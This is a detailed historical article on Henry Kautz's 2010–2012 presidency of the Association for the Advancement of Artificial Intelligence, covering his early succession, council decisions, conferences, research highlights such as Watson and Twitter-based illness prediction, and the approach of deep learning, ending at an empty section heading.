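# Henry Kautz's presidency of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 2010–2012

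## Kautz's route to the presidency and the association he took over

Henry Kautz, an American computer scientist, was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) from March 2010 to July 2012, while he chaired the computer science department at the University of Rochester in New York State. AAAI is a scientific society founded in 1979 as the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. Kautz is the twentieth name on its list of past presidents, which begins with Allen Newell, Edward Feigenbaum and Marvin Minsky, all pioneers of the field. Shortly before he took office, a panel of AI researchers had studied the long-term effects of their work on society at the request of Eric Horvitz, AAAI's president from 2007 to 2009. Kautz's term came just before deep learning, a way of training computers on large amounts of data, became the dominant approach to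 AI.

### What AAAI does and what its president can do

In its press release on Kautz's election, the University of Rochester (2009) called AAAI the world's largest professional society for AI researchers and said it had 3,200 members and supported 26 major conferences a year. The main one is the annual AAAI conference, where researchers from all parts of the field present papers. For 2010 the society also planned smaller meetings on narrower subjects, such as social media and AI in computer games, and a series of autumn symposia near Washington. It publishes *AI Magazine* as well as journals and books, and represents AI researchers to governments and the public.

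Under AAAI's current bylaws, which may differ in places from those of 2010, the president is the "principal executive officer" and chairs the meetings of the members and of the Executive Council, the society's governing body. The president appoints the secretary-treasurer and the heads of the standing committees, subject to the council's approval, and can set up committees to study particular questions. The council holds the corporate powers and decides by majority vote. It has sixteen voting members: four officers (the president, president-elect, past president and secretary-treasurer) and twelve councilors elected by the membership. The voting arrangements were probably the same in Kautz's day, since a council vote in January 2010 also accounts for sixteen people. A president can therefore propose and guide AAAI's decisions, but Kautz could in principle have been outvoted on any decision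 it made in these years.

### Kautz's research

Kautz studied mathematics at Cornell University and creative writing at Johns Hopkins University, where he wrote plays, before he turned to computer science at the University of Toronto. He received his doctorate from the University of Rochester in 1987. The university's staff profile, *Henry Kautz*, lists posts at AT&T's laboratories in the 1990s, a professorship at the University of Washington from 2000 to 2006, a year at Kodak's research laboratories, and the chair of the Rochester department from 2007. He had also served on AAAI's Executive Council as a councilor until 2001.

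Much of his research concerned logical reasoning by computer, particularly satisfiability. The problem is to determine whether a set of statements can each be made true or false so that every one of a given set of conditions is met. For example, the statements might be A, B and C, and the conditions "A or B", "not A or C" and "not B or not C". If all three statements are true, the condition "not B or not C" fails. If A and C are true and B is false, every condition holds. With *n* statements there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations, which is more than a billion when *n* is 30, so trying them all soon takes too long.

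Kautz helped develop the first randomized local search algorithms for this problem, according to *Henry Kautz receives ACM AAAI Allen Newell Award*, a notice from ROC HCI, a Rochester research group on human-computer interaction. Such a program starts from a random combination and changes one statement at a time, mostly choosing changes that leave fewer conditions unmet, with some random moves to avoid getting stuck. It can find a solution quickly where one exists, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists. The University of Virginia, where Kautz now works, describes this part of his research as practical algorithms for "worst-case intractable problems", meaning problems whose hardest examples would take impossibly long to solve but whose everyday examples are often manageable.

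One use of these algorithms is planning, which in AI means finding a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to a goal. To plan how a robot should rearrange some boxes, a program can treat "the robot lifts box 2 at step 3" as one of the statements, write the physical constraints as conditions, and read the plan off the solution. Kautz's doctoral thesis was on plan recognition, the reverse problem, in which a program observes what somebody does and infers their goal. For example, if someone fills a pan with water and takes out a packet of pasta, the program could infer that they are probably making dinner.

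Kautz later applied the idea of inferring intentions to assistive technology. At the University of Washington, he started an interdisciplinary effort to build aids for people with cognitive disabilities. According to ROC HCI, one of his systems worked out users' destinations to help them find their way.

### The kinds of AI in 2010

Kautz's early work was in symbolic AI, in which a program reasons over explicit statements such as rules or logical formulas. A symbolic program for diagnosing car faults might contain the rule "if the lights are dim and the engine does not turn over, suspect the battery", which one person wrote and another can read. In machine learning, programmers supply examples and an algorithm finds the pattern. Given the records of thousands of repaired cars, the algorithm would adjust the numbers in a statistical model until the model's predictions matched the faults that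 mechanics had found.

A neural network is a type of machine-learning model made of many simple units, loosely inspired by nerve cells. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes on an output that depends on the total. Training adjusts the weights. Deep learning uses neural networks with many layers, so that later layers can build on what earlier ones detect, for example by combining edges into shapes and shapes into faces. The approaches overlap in practice. Kautz worked on both pure logic and probabilistic reasoning, in which a program weighs uncertain evidence instead of deriving certain conclusions.

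Enthusiasm and funding for AI have repeatedly risen and fallen, in periods researchers call AI summers and AI winters. In *The Third AI Summer*, a lecture to AAAI's 2020 conference, Kautz (2020) traced the first summer to optimism about general problem solving, the second to knowledge engineering (writing down experts' knowledge for a program to use), and the third to machine learning. His slides for a later version of the talk (Kautz, 2021) date the first summer to 1948–1966, under the heading "Irrational Exuberance", and the winter after it to 1967–1977. He also argued that each summer left lasting insights. He made these judgements more than seven years after his presidency ended, so they don't show what he expected in 2010.

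### How he became president a year early

Since 1985, AAAI presidents have normally served six years: two as president-elect, two as president and two as past president. Kautz won election in 2009. A University of Rochester release of 14 August that year prematurely announced him as the society's new president, when he was still president-elect. The president was Martha Pollack, a University of Michigan computer scientist whose research, like his, combined AI with assistive technology. She had taken office in July, and Kautz would normally have succeeded her in the summer of 2011.

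Pollack resigned in March 2010. *AAAI Leadership Transition* (Pollack and Kautz, 2010), a joint notice to members, described the succession. Kautz took over the president's duties immediately, as the bylaws then required of a president-elect. He would carry them out until the society's annual business meeting that summer, then begin his own full two-year term a year early. His promotion left the office of president-elect vacant, so members would elect a successor during 2010. Horvitz, who had already served a year as past president, agreed to stay an extra year, which kept that office filled throughout Kautz's presidency.

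Pollack's university had promoted her weeks earlier. A University of Michigan news release of 26 February, *U-M School of Information Dean Martha Pollack named vice provost* (2010), gives 1 July as the start of her new post. It does not mention AAAI, and the timing does not establish why she resigned.

AAAI held the business meeting during its 2010 conference, in Atlanta from 11 to 15 July. Under the bylaws, a term of office runs from the end of one annual meeting to the end of another, and AAAI had scheduled its 2012 conference in Toronto for 22 to 26 July. Kautz therefore served about four months in Pollack's place and then two years in his own right, about 28 months in all, although the usual dating of his presidency, "2010–2012", does not show the extra months.

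| Office | Normal timetable for someone elected in 2009 | Kautz's actual service |
|---|---|---|
| President-elect | Summer 2009 to summer 2011 | Summer 2009 to March 2010 |
| President | Summer 2011 to summer 2013 | March 2010 to July 2012 |
| Past president | Summer 2013 to summer 2015 | July 2012 to summer 2014 |

Kautz had about eight months to prepare instead of two years. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University followed him as president, and a volume of conference proceedings from her term lists him among AAAI's officers as past president.

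### What he said he would do

Kautz described his plans in a press release in August 2009, when he still expected to take charge two years later. He said the number of American students who wanted to major in computer science had risen sharply over the past year after a long decline. One of his priorities would be to support that recovery by putting more of AAAI's resources into education in AI subjects, including robotics and natural language understanding, which aims to make computers understand ordinary speech and writing. He did not specify a sum or programme. The council's minutes and the society's news give some idea of what became of the promise.

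In the university's press release, Kautz also described AI research broadly, as a single framework for understanding computation in both man-made and natural systems, including computers, brains and social networks. As a scientific example, he cited machine learning, which had revealed connections that might help explain how human brains learn. In engineering, he said that anyone who searched Google or received a recommendation from Amazon was already using AI algorithms. His description did not mention machines with human-level intelligence. The release does mention the dangers of AI in military systems, in connection with Horvitz's panel, and Kautz expected AAAI to help draw up a code of ethics.

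The statement is good evidence of how he wanted to present AI and the society to the public, but weaker evidence of his full agenda, because his employer's press office chose what to print and he spoke of education as only one of his priorities.

### The state of the association

The Executive Council met by conference call on 8 December 2009, three months before the change of president. Pollack chaired the meeting, and Kautz was absent. According to the minutes in AAAI's magazine, Ted Senator, the secretary-treasurer, expected an operating deficit for 2009 about $45,000 smaller than the council had budgeted for. AAAI had made substantial cuts in 2008, and Senator expected the 2010 budget to stay within its target of drawing 3–5 percent from its investments. He attributed this partly to expanded conference services and partly to the improved state of the investments.

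Those investments had gained 35 percent since their low point in April 2009, at the bottom of a market crash. A fund that had lost 26 percent would need a gain of that size just to return to its earlier value, and one that had lost 40 percent would still be about a fifth below it. The minutes do not include the size of AAAI's losses, so it is unclear from them whether the society had fully recovered.

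The council worried more about membership, which had dropped in 2009. Councilors blamed mainly the recession, but also the lack of an AAAI conference that year, since many members renew when they attend. They discussed prizes for members who recruited others, a presence on Facebook and LinkedIn, more members from outside the United States on the council and committees, and a poster about AI to send to computer science departments. Most thought the best hope of keeping members was to create senior and honorary grades of membership.

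The shortage of money also affected a project related to Kautz's promise on education. AI Topics, a website that AAAI had run since 2000, explained the field to school pupils, undergraduates, teachers and journalists, but its news page had been dormant for months. Some councilors wanted to move it to Wikipedia, which had far more readers, while others distrusted Wikipedia's lack of oversight. When the council discussed possible funding from the *AI Journal*, members suggested ideas such as teaching materials on robotics for schools, but agreed that AI Topics was the best fit. In January 2010 the council voted 10 to 1, with one abstention, to give the site a one-time payment of $10,000 and require it to fund itself after that.

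Two larger ideas were still undecided. Ron Brachman, a former president, was working out how AAAI might appoint a government liaison, who would advise officials in Washington on AI and tell researchers about funding. Pollack had been asking other societies about a joint conference to bring the field's scattered specialties together. The societies were generally interested, and the council left the decision to the Executive Committee, to be made in the coming months. Under the current bylaws, that committee consists of the four officers, including the president-elect.

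## What the council minutes and official news record

AAAI reported its business in "AAAI News", a column in *AI Magazine* by Carol Hamilton, the society's executive director. The column appeared in all four issues of 2010, according to *AI Magazine, Volume 31*, a contents list from the computer science bibliography dblp. The columns mix announcements with minutes of the Executive Council, and two sets of minutes supply most of the detail about the council's work in this period. They cover the December 2009 conference call that Kautz missed and a two-hour call on 27 April 2012, three months before he stepped down.

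That leaves a gap of more than two years. AAAI expected councilors to attend at least two meetings a year, so the council must have met several times in between. It planned another meeting for the summer of 2012. If a project from 2009 is missing from the April 2012 minutes, the council may have dropped it, finished it, or had no reason to discuss it that day.

AAAI's minutes list who took part and what the council decided. They often name the person who reported on a subject, but that person may have been passing on somebody else's idea. For the January 2010 vote on the AI Topics website, AAAI printed the totals without the names, so it is unclear how Kautz voted, or whether he was one of the four people who did not take part. AAAI gave no totals for the decisions of April 2012. Its account of that meeting also mistakenly says the council approved the minutes of a meeting in "July 2012",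 which was still three months away.

### Membership and honours

The senior member grade, which councilors had favoured in December 2009 as a way to keep members, began during Kautz's term. AAAI named its first nine senior members at AAAI-11, its August 2011 conference in San Francisco. Candidates needed at least ten years of professional activity and five consecutive years of AAAI membership. Involvement in AAAI and endorsements from its fellows also counted, according to *AAAI grants Dr. desJardins Senior Member status*, a notice from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, about one of the nine. AAAI reserved fellowship, a higher honour, for unusual distinction over a decade or more, and gave it to six people in 2012.

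The five-year rule was the part of the scheme most likely to keep people in the society, since members who let their subscriptions lapse would presumably have had to start counting again. But few people received the title. AAAI could choose up to 25 a year, and after the first nine it named only four in 2012. The thirteen equal roughly one in 250 of its 2009 members. They include Ted Senator, the secretary-treasurer, and Adele Howe, who was on the council in 2012, both of whom were unlikely to leave AAAI anyway. The April 2012 minutes do not give a membership total, so it is hard to judge whether the grade worked. AAAI was still taking applications for it in 2026, with the same annual limit.

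The Feigenbaum Prize also predates Kautz's presidency. It awards $10,000 every two years for AI research that uses experimental methods and demonstrates its results in real-world settings. The Feigenbaum Nii Foundation provides the money and AAAI administers the prize. In its first announcement of the prize, which quotes Pollack as president, AAAI promised to make the first award at its Atlanta conference in July 2010.

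AAAI made the award a year late, at AAAI-11, and did not explain the delay when it named the winners. Sebastian Thrun of Stanford University and William "Red" Whittaker of Carnegie Mellon University shared the prize for their work on self-driving vehicles. Thrun's team had won the DARPA Grand Challenge in 2005 and Whittaker's the DARPA Urban Challenge in 2007, both driverless-vehicle competitions run by the US Defense Department's research agency. Horvitz chaired the prize committee and is quoted in AAAI's press release. Neither announcement mentions Kautz.

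Every news release that AAAI lists from 2010 and 2011 is about an honour: new fellows in both years, the Feigenbaum Prize and the first senior members. The list shows what the society chose to publicise and is a poor guide to how the council spent its time.

### Education and public information

Kautz had promised in 2009 to put more of AAAI's resources into education. Two of the society's projects fit that promise, but AAAI had started both before he became president.

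The Symposium on Educational Advances in Artificial Intelligence met for the first time alongside AAAI-10, the Atlanta conference. It covered teaching AI at every level from primary school to postgraduate training, but not the use of AI in teaching, such as tutoring programs. The plans included refereed papers, panels, invited talks and a workshop where new lecturers and teaching assistants could find mentors. The conference's robot exhibition had a separate track for students and teachers, and its video competition had one for teaching videos.

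In autumn 2012 AAAI was preparing a fourth symposium for its 2013 conference, which implies that it had held one every year since 2010. The symposium therefore continued throughout Kautz's term, even though conference sponsorship was falling by the end. The minutes do not include the symposium's cost, so it is unclear from them whether AAAI spent more on it over time.

The other project was reviving AI Topics with the $10,000 that the council had approved in January 2010. The resolution authorised Bruce Buchanan, a former AAAI president, to form an editorial board that would oversee the choice of material. The board could look into advertising and seek donations, but had to consult the chair of AAAI's development committee before asking any individual for a specific gift.

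These conditions addressed a concern of Sheila McIlraith, who led the committee on the site's future. She had told the council in December that AI Topics would succeed only if it could pay for itself and find dependable volunteers. The council had also recommended a plan for a strong presence on Wikipedia, possibly with a project devoted to AI. AI Topics was not on the agenda in April 2012, and the minutes do not show whether Buchanan's board found a source of income or whether anyone started the Wikipedia project.

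Education in general was not on that agenda either. The closest item was a plan by the Computing Research Association (CRA), a separate organisation that represents computing researchers in North America, to produce more careers material for young computer scientists. The AAAI council may have approved new spending on education at one of the meetings between 2010 and 2012, but the evidence from the beginning and end of the term shows AAAI continuing one existing project, which is less than Kautz promised.

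### Relations with government and other societies

Ron Brachman proposed a government liaison, which he thought could be one person or a committee, to advise officials and inform researchers. Officials might need advice when designing a funding programme or making an important appointment, and the liaison would also offer AAAI's help to agencies before they asked. For researchers, the liaison would gather news of grants, committees and other activities in Washington in one place.

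He asked the council for a list of the most important agencies and people, and for the names of AI researchers who already knew them. He also wanted to define AAAI's relationship with CRA and its Computing Community Consortium, to avoid duplicating their efforts.

The risk of duplication was real. At the April 2012 meeting Carla Brodley, AAAI's representative to CRA, reported on the outlook for National Science Foundation funding in 2013, the kind of news Brachman wanted his liaison to pass on. She also described the Leadership in Science Policy Institute, which the consortium had founded the year before to train a small group of computing researchers. They would attend a one-day workshop in Washington to learn from policy experts, congressional staff and agency officials how the government makes science policy.

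The minutes of that meeting do not mention a government liaison of AAAI's own. Perhaps the council had come to rely on CRA for its dealings with Washington, but the minutes record no such decision. Brodley, AAAI's link to CRA, was about to step down, and AAAI had to find her successor that summer. The two organisations also cooperated at AAAI-12, the Toronto conference, where the consortium joined AAAI in giving prizes for research on sustainability.

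The proposed joint meeting of AI's specialties, which the minutes call a federated conference, was Pollack's project. The council had supported it enthusiastically in the summer of 2009. She and Hamilton then consulted the organisers of the Federated Computing Research Conference, which brings several computing conferences together. They found that AAAI's conference would not fit in well, because the event was designed for smaller conferences and limited the number of parallel sessions.

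Councilors also considered a non-technical meeting, with invited talks, tutorials and panels about the field as a whole. It would not compete with the specialist conferences, and they thought it could inspire students. They were less sure how attendees would pay for travel. One suggestion was to add evening poster sessions, presumably because researchers find it easier to get travel money when they are presenting work, and another was to apply for government grants.

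Pollack resigned in the months when the Executive Committee was due to decide on the federated conference, and the idea does not appear in the April 2012 minutes. In autumn 2012 AAAI announced that it would hold its 2014 conference together with the Cognitive Science Society's in Québec City. This arrangement was much smaller, involving only two societies, and AAAI did not connect it with Pollack's plan in the announcement.

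### Elections and the choice of programme chairs

The clearest changes from Kautz's term were in how AAAI ran itself. In April 2012 Hamilton told the council that the coming election would be the society's first electronic one. For the 2010 election, AAAI had planned to mail a paper ballot to every regular member. In 2012 it would mail them only to the 175 or so regular members it could not reach electronically. The council discussed how to make later elections fully electronic, and Senator agreed to work with Hamilton on a bylaw change that members would vote on in the same election.

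Hamilton also announced that the ballot would include two presidential candidates for the first time. Veloso was already president-elect and due to take over in July, so the two were competing to follow her. AAAI lists Thomas Dietterich as the next president, from 2014 to 2016. The announcement implies that earlier ballots had offered only one candidate, in which case Kautz had no official opponent when he was elected in 2009. Members had more choice in council elections. In autumn 2012, AAAI described a system in which a committee nominated eight people each year for four seats. The minutes do not record who proposed a contested presidential election.

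The council also changed how AAAI chose the programme cochairs of its main conference, who oversee the selection of papers. Previously, members of the conference committee discussed candidates, and the committee's chair then made a recommendation to the president. In future the council would help draw up the list of names and vote on the final choice. The issue came up because AAAI was looking for cochairs for its 2013 conference, and Dieter Fox, a councilor, reported on the search. AAAI later appointed Marie desJardins, one of the first senior members, and Michael Littman of Brown University.

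### Sponsorship and the missing robots

Money for conferences was still a problem at the end of Kautz's term. Hamilton reported that sponsorship for AAAI-12 was down, though the minutes include no figure, and asked councilors to help raise funds. The conference had several new events to pay for, including some in honour of the computing pioneer Alan Turing. Alan Schultz, a councilor from the US Naval Research Laboratory, said government agencies could no longer support conferences routinely. Councilors suggested possible sponsors in Canada, where the conference was about to take place. The council also discussed selling institutions a new kind of registration in later years.

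The conference had also lost its robot exhibition, a traditional attraction. AAAI had planned the nineteenth edition of the exhibition and its workshop for 2010, with robots that would play chess on a real board, fetch household objects or learn tasks from human demonstrations. In April 2012 Hamilton told the council that plans for an exhibition in Toronto had not worked out. The minutes do not give a reason, so blaming the shortage of sponsors would be a guess.

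Councilors agreed that the conference, then twelve weeks away, should include robotics. Veloso suggested a quick call for posters, videos and demonstrations of AI in robotics, which researchers could prepare faster than a full exhibition. The council approved up to $5,000 for this, according to the April minutes. AAAI again planned a robotics programme for 2013.

Kautz had said he wanted AAAI to support education in robotics, among other subjects. The $5,000 was meant to bring robotics researchers to the conference, so it does not count as support for education.

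### Kautz's own part

The table lists the projects and decisions by when they began, with the people whom AAAI's minutes and announcements connect with each one.

| Project or decision | Begun | People named |
|---|---|---|
| Feigenbaum Prize | Before Kautz took over | Pollack, Horvitz |
| Senior-member grade | Proposed before, introduced during his term | None individually |
| Education symposium | Planned before, first held during his term | None |
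| Revival of AI Topics | Before | McIlraith, Buchanan |
| Government liaison | Before | Brachman |
| Federated conference | Before | Pollack, Hamilton |
| Electronic and contested elections | During | Hamilton, Senator |
| Council vote on programme chairs | During | Fox |
| Robotics money for 2012 | During | Veloso, Hamilton |
| Local fundraising for 2013 | During | Kautz |

Kautz's name appears only in the last row. He told the April meeting that the conference committee would ask the University of Washington, Microsoft and Google to help with the 2013 conference in Bellevue, near Seattle, including its social events and fundraising. In the minutes this is the committee's plan rather than his own, though as a former professor at the university he may well have had useful contacts there.

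This probably understates his influence. A president who chairs a meeting can shape its agenda and settle much beforehand, and minutes seldom record either. Until April 2012 Kautz also received the recommendations for programme cochairs. AAAI was looking for its 2013 cochairs about fifteen months before that conference. If it followed the same timetable for the 2012 conference in Toronto, he would have received the names of its cochairs, Joerg Hoffmann and Bart Selman, in about the spring of 2011. The new procedure gave the final vote to the whole council, and the minutes do not record whether he was for or against it.

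## What the conferences of 2010 to 2012 show about AI research

AAAI-10, AAAI-11 and AAAI-12, the society's main conferences under Kautz, accepted papers from every part of AI. Their programmes are therefore a useful sample of research in the field just before deep learning became dominant. However, they underrepresent neural network researchers, who mostly published elsewhere, particularly at the conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (then known as NIPS). The programmes are weaker evidence about Kautz, since programme chairs and reviewers selected the papers.

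### Tracks and workshops

AAAI added five special tracks to the main technical track at its 2010 conference. "AI and the Web" and "AI and Bioinformatics" covered applications. "Physically Grounded AI" was for robots and other systems that sense and act in the real world, and "Integrated Intelligence" was for systems that combine several abilities. The fifth was "Challenges in AI". Organisers mostly use special tracks to encourage certain kinds of work, so these were not necessarily the largest areas of research.

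The Web track covered both symbolic AI and machine learning. Its 2012 papers, listed in dblp's *26th AAAI 2012*, included one on the logic of database queries and another on location-based social networks, which used data about where people and their friends had been.

Computational sustainability, which uses AI to balance environmental, economic and social needs, grew quickly during Kautz's term. AAAI invited Carla Gomes of Cornell University to speak about it in 2010, with examples from wildlife conservation, poverty and renewable energy. The conference added a special track on the subject in 2011. In 2012 the track had its own prizes, and Gomes was one of its two chairs.

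The workshops were smaller and more specialised. There were thirteen in 2010 and fifteen in 2011, and both years included one on plan recognition, the subject of Kautz's doctoral thesis. Kautz also helped organise a 2011 workshop on software that tracks what its user is doing. *Reports of the AAAI 2011 Conference Workshops* (Agmon, Agrawal and colleagues, 2012) summarises his keynote there, on helping people find their way and manage their time. He warned that users might have to guess what such a system would do.

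### Robots, games and general intelligence

Leslie Kaelbling of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gave the 2010 keynote on general-purpose robots, one of the field's oldest ambitions, and thought there was still "a long way to go". Michael Thielscher, who was moving to the University of New South Wales, was more hopeful about general intelligence. His example was general game playing, in which a program receives the rules of an unfamiliar game and has to learn to play it well without human help. One of his programs had won AAAI's competition for this in 2006. He wanted researchers to aim for robots with the same flexibility, and argued that this would require integrating AI's various successful methods.

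Most of the other invited speakers that year discussed practical subjects, including cancer treatment, care of the elderly and industrial decision-making. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge was an exception, speaking about routes to superhuman intelligence.

*AI Theory and Practice* (Horvitz, Getoor and colleagues, 2010), a twelve-page panel discussion of AI's hard challenges and opportunities, appeared in the autumn issue of *AI Magazine*. Kautz is the last of its eight authors. The other seven are the speakers listed on Microsoft's event page, also titled *AI Theory and Practice*, which does not mention Kautz as a speaker. He may have helped with the printed version or spoken without being listed, so his name on the article is weak evidence that he shared the panelists' views.

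Kautz sat on a panel at AAAI-11 to mark the society's 25th conference. The recordings in *25th AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence, San Francisco 2011* (2011) list nine other participants, including Horvitz and Edward Feigenbaum.

### Watson

The keynote at AAAI-11 was about Watson, IBM's question-answering program. In February 2011 Watson had played two games of *Jeopardy!*, an American quiz show, against Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the show's most successful champions. Watson finished with $77,147, Jennings with $24,000 and Rutter with $21,600.

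David Ferrucci, who led the project, described the method in an abstract that AAAI published before the conference. Watson generated many possible answers to each clue, rather than looking up a single answer in a database, and gathered evidence for and against each. A large collection of algorithms then scored the candidates. For a clue about a city, for example, one algorithm might check whether a candidate was a city, and another might measure how well a passage about it matched the wording of the clue.

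Some of these scores were more reliable than others, so IBM used machine learning to decide how much each should count. Its researchers trained the system on old clues with known answers, mainly using a technique called logistic regression. In its basic form, this multiplies each score *s* by a learned weight *w*, adds a constant *b*, and converts the total *z* into a confidence between 0 and 1:

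*z* = *b* + *w*<sub>1</sub>*s*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*s*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>*n*</sub>*s*<sub>*n*</sub>

confidence = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>)

Suppose there are only two scores, with weights of 2 and 1, and the constant is −2. A candidate that scores 0.9 and 0.8 has a total of 0.6 and a confidence of about 65 percent. One that scores 0.2 and 0.9 has a total of −0.7 and a confidence of about 33 percent. The second candidate does better on the second score, but training gave the first score more weight.

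Watson needed these estimates because a wrong response in *Jeopardy!* costs money. It had about three seconds to find an answer and decide whether its confidence was high enough to press the buzzer. It also used its confidence to set its bets. At the end of the first game, when every contestant had to respond, Watson answered Toronto to a clue about American cities. The correct answer was Chicago, but Watson had bet only $947.

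Watson is a good example of what integration meant in 2011. Ferrucci listed natural language processing, information retrieval, machine learning, parallel computing and symbolic reasoning among the techniques it used. People designed most of the individual scoring algorithms, and machine learning determined how much weight to give each one. In deep learning, by contrast, training also shapes the intermediate steps the system uses to reach its answer. The match was strong evidence that a program could answer short factual questions on many subjects, but it did not test whether Watson could hold a conversation or carry out a long chain of reasoning.

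### Prize papers

The two outstanding papers of 2010 were both about symbolic AI, according to another set of recordings, *24th AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Atlanta 2010* (2010). One examined programs that reason about the Semantic Web, a project to label information on web pages so that computers can draw conclusions from it. The other proposed a new way to turn planning into a satisfiability problem. Kautz had helped pioneer this general approach to planning in the 1990s.

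Both winning papers in 2012 were about learning from data. Suicheng Gu and Yuhong Guo of Temple University worked on support vector machines, which learn to sort examples into categories. In the simplest case, the algorithm draws a boundary between two groups that leaves the widest possible gap on either side. It can draw curved boundaries by using a kernel, a function that measures how similar two examples are. The standard method requires the table of similarities, *K*, to satisfy *c*<sup>T</sup>*Kc* ≥ 0 for every list of numbers *c*. This guarantees that training cannot get stuck on a solution that is not the best one. Some natural measures of similarity do not meet this condition, and Gu and Guo developed a way to use them.

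The other winning paper, from Zhejiang University in China, was about summarising documents. It defined a good summary as the set of sentences from which a program could best reconstruct the rest of the document. This gave the program a goal without requiring example summaries.

Two papers a year are too few to prove a trend, and different people chose the winners. But the change fits the direction of Kautz's research. In 2012, AAAI gave an honourable mention to a paper he wrote with Adam Sadilek, his doctoral student, and Vincent Silenzio of Rochester's medical school.

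### Predicting illness from Twitter

Earlier researchers had used social media to estimate how common flu was in a whole country. In *Predicting Disease Transmission from Geo-Tagged Micro-Blog Data*, Sadilek, Kautz and Silenzio tried to predict whether and when a particular person would fall ill.

The researchers started with Twitter posts that carried the sender's location. A text classifier, a program that learns to sort pieces of writing, picked out the posts in which people seemed to be describing their own symptoms. It had to distinguish people who were ill from people who were, for example, sick of the weather. The locations and times of the posts showed who had recently been near whom, and Twitter's records showed who was friends with whom. The researchers used this information to build a probabilistic model that estimated each person's chance of becoming ill. Sadilek gave the example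 of estimating how likely you are to be ill soon if three of your friends have flu-like symptoms and you have recently met eight people who complained of runny noses and headaches.

The authors reported "high precision and good recall". Precision is the share of the model's predicted cases that are real, and recall is the share of real cases that it predicts. If 100 out of 10,000 people are about to fall ill, and a model names 50 people of whom 45 fall ill, its precision is 90 percent and its recall is 45 percent.

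Overall accuracy would be a poor measure here, because a program that always predicted good health would be right 99 percent of the time. This makes it hard to interpret the claim in *Twitter Data Can Tell You Up To 8 Days In Advance*, a trade article in Social Media Today, that the system was nearly 90 percent accurate almost eight days ahead.

In related work the same year, the Rochester researchers analysed 2.5 million messages. They found that having infected friends and having recently been in the same places as infected people sharply raised a person's chance of falling ill. However, the researchers inferred illness from what people wrote, not from medical tests. Friends may also fall ill together because they ate at the same restaurant, or may be similarly inclined to complain online. A model can make good predictions without separating these explanations from contagion.

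The project was typical of the data-driven AI of its day. It trained statistical models on a large amount of messy data that people had produced for other reasons. It also led to practical work. Kautz's CV lists $481,939 from the National Science Foundation for a follow-up called TwitterHealth, and a 2016 award for a system that used social media to help prevent food poisoning.

### What the speakers in Toronto expected

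Kautz gave his presidential address, "Revisiting the Dream", at AAAI-12 on 24 July 2012, at the end of his term. In the abstract, he wrote that AI researchers had spent much of the field's history retreating from its founders' ambitions, giving up on general intelligence to work on smaller, better-defined tasks. He wrote that the subfields were now coming together again and that achieving the old dream was "no longer fanciful". He expected computerised personal servants, self-driving vehicles, a universal translator and "the solution to the mysteries of the brain".

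This was a much bolder view of AI than the one in his 2009 press release, in which he had pointed to Google searches and Amazon recommendations. Several other speakers had evidence for it. Sebastian Thrun reported on Google's self-driving cars. Ross King of the University of Manchester described Adam, a robot that formed hypotheses about yeast genes and ran experiments to test them. Regina Barzilay of MIT had developed a program that played the strategy game *Civilization* significantly better after extracting advice from a written guide.

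Translation was a harder case. A few hours after Kautz's address, Luis von Ahn of Carnegie Mellon University introduced Duolingo, then a project to translate the web with the help of language learners. He wanted people to translate because machine translations were still so badly written that reading more than a few lines gave him a headache.

Joshua Tenenbaum of MIT also saw fields converging, in his case AI and cognitive science. Young children were still far better than machines at common sense and at learning from a few examples. To address this, he proposed combining probability with the grammars, logic and other structures of symbolic AI.

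At the conference, Judea Pearl of the University of California, Los Angeles, gave his Turing Award lecture on how computers can reason about cause and effect. Fisher (2012), in *Judea Pearl's Turing Award Lecture at AAAI-12*, reported that he began by thanking the AAAI community for its support. Pearl's mathematics addresses the kind of problem that the Twitter study raises, which is whether one thing causes another or the two merely occur together. He promised to discuss the limitations of "big data" as well as its opportunities.

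Kautz was right that AI was about to make rapid progress on its old ambitions. Most of these speakers expected that progress to come mainly from combining existing methods, as IBM had done with Watson. The subfields did move closer together over the following decade, but largely because one method, deep learning, proved effective in all of them.

### How near deep learning was

Deep learning produced important results before Kautz left office. In 2011 Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu of Microsoft Research used a deep neural network to transcribe telephone conversations. The network reduced the share of wrongly transcribed words on a standard test from 27.4 to 18.5 percent. In June 2012 researchers at Google and Stanford University reported that a large network trained on unlabelled images from YouTube had learned to detect cats.

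Andrew Ng of Stanford, one of the researchers on the YouTube project, spoke in Toronto the following month about an online machine learning course that had enrolled more than 100,000 students. His biography in the programme lists deep learning as his current research, but the term does not appear in the abstract of his or any other invited talk.

The result that convinced many researchers came in the autumn of 2012, a few months after Kautz's term ended. ImageNet was an annual competition in which programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses for each photograph and was marked wrong only if all five missed. The winning error rate had been 28.2 percent in 2010 and 25.8 percent in 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto reached 15.3 percent with a deep neural network, while the next best team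 reached 26.2 percent.

AAAI's plans from that period show little sign of the change. AAAI-12 had a new set of talks on the state of the art in particular areas. The areas AAAI listed included constraint programming, games, knowledge representation, planning and robotics, but not machine learning. In autumn 2012 the society invited papers for its 2013 conference on many topics, including machine learning, computer vision and evolutionary computation, but did not list neural networks.

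These omissions are good evidence that deep learning was marginal at AAAI, but much weaker evidence that AI researchers in general had overlooked it. The list of topics was not meant to be complete, and a paper on neural networks would have fitted under machine learning. AAAI also held workshops on combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning in 2010 and 2012. Most importantly, the researchers behind the breakthroughs could publish elsewhere, as Krizhevsky and his colleagues did when they presented their ImageNet paper at NIPS in December 2012.

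### Kautz's later view of the period

Kautz returned to these years in his 2020 lecture *The Third AI Summer*, which *AI Magazine* published as an article in 2022. If the third summer, which he credited to machine learning, began with the ImageNet result, his whole presidency fell at the end of the second winter. "Winter" is an odd name for a period that included Watson's victory and Google's self-driving cars, and Kautz himself was optimistic in July 2012. The name makes more sense in comparison with the years that followed, when enthusiasm and funding rose far above their level during his term.

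He did not expect a third AI winter to follow. None had arrived by December 2026, when companies were spending far more on AI than at the time of his lecture.

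## The debate over AI's long-term effects during the term

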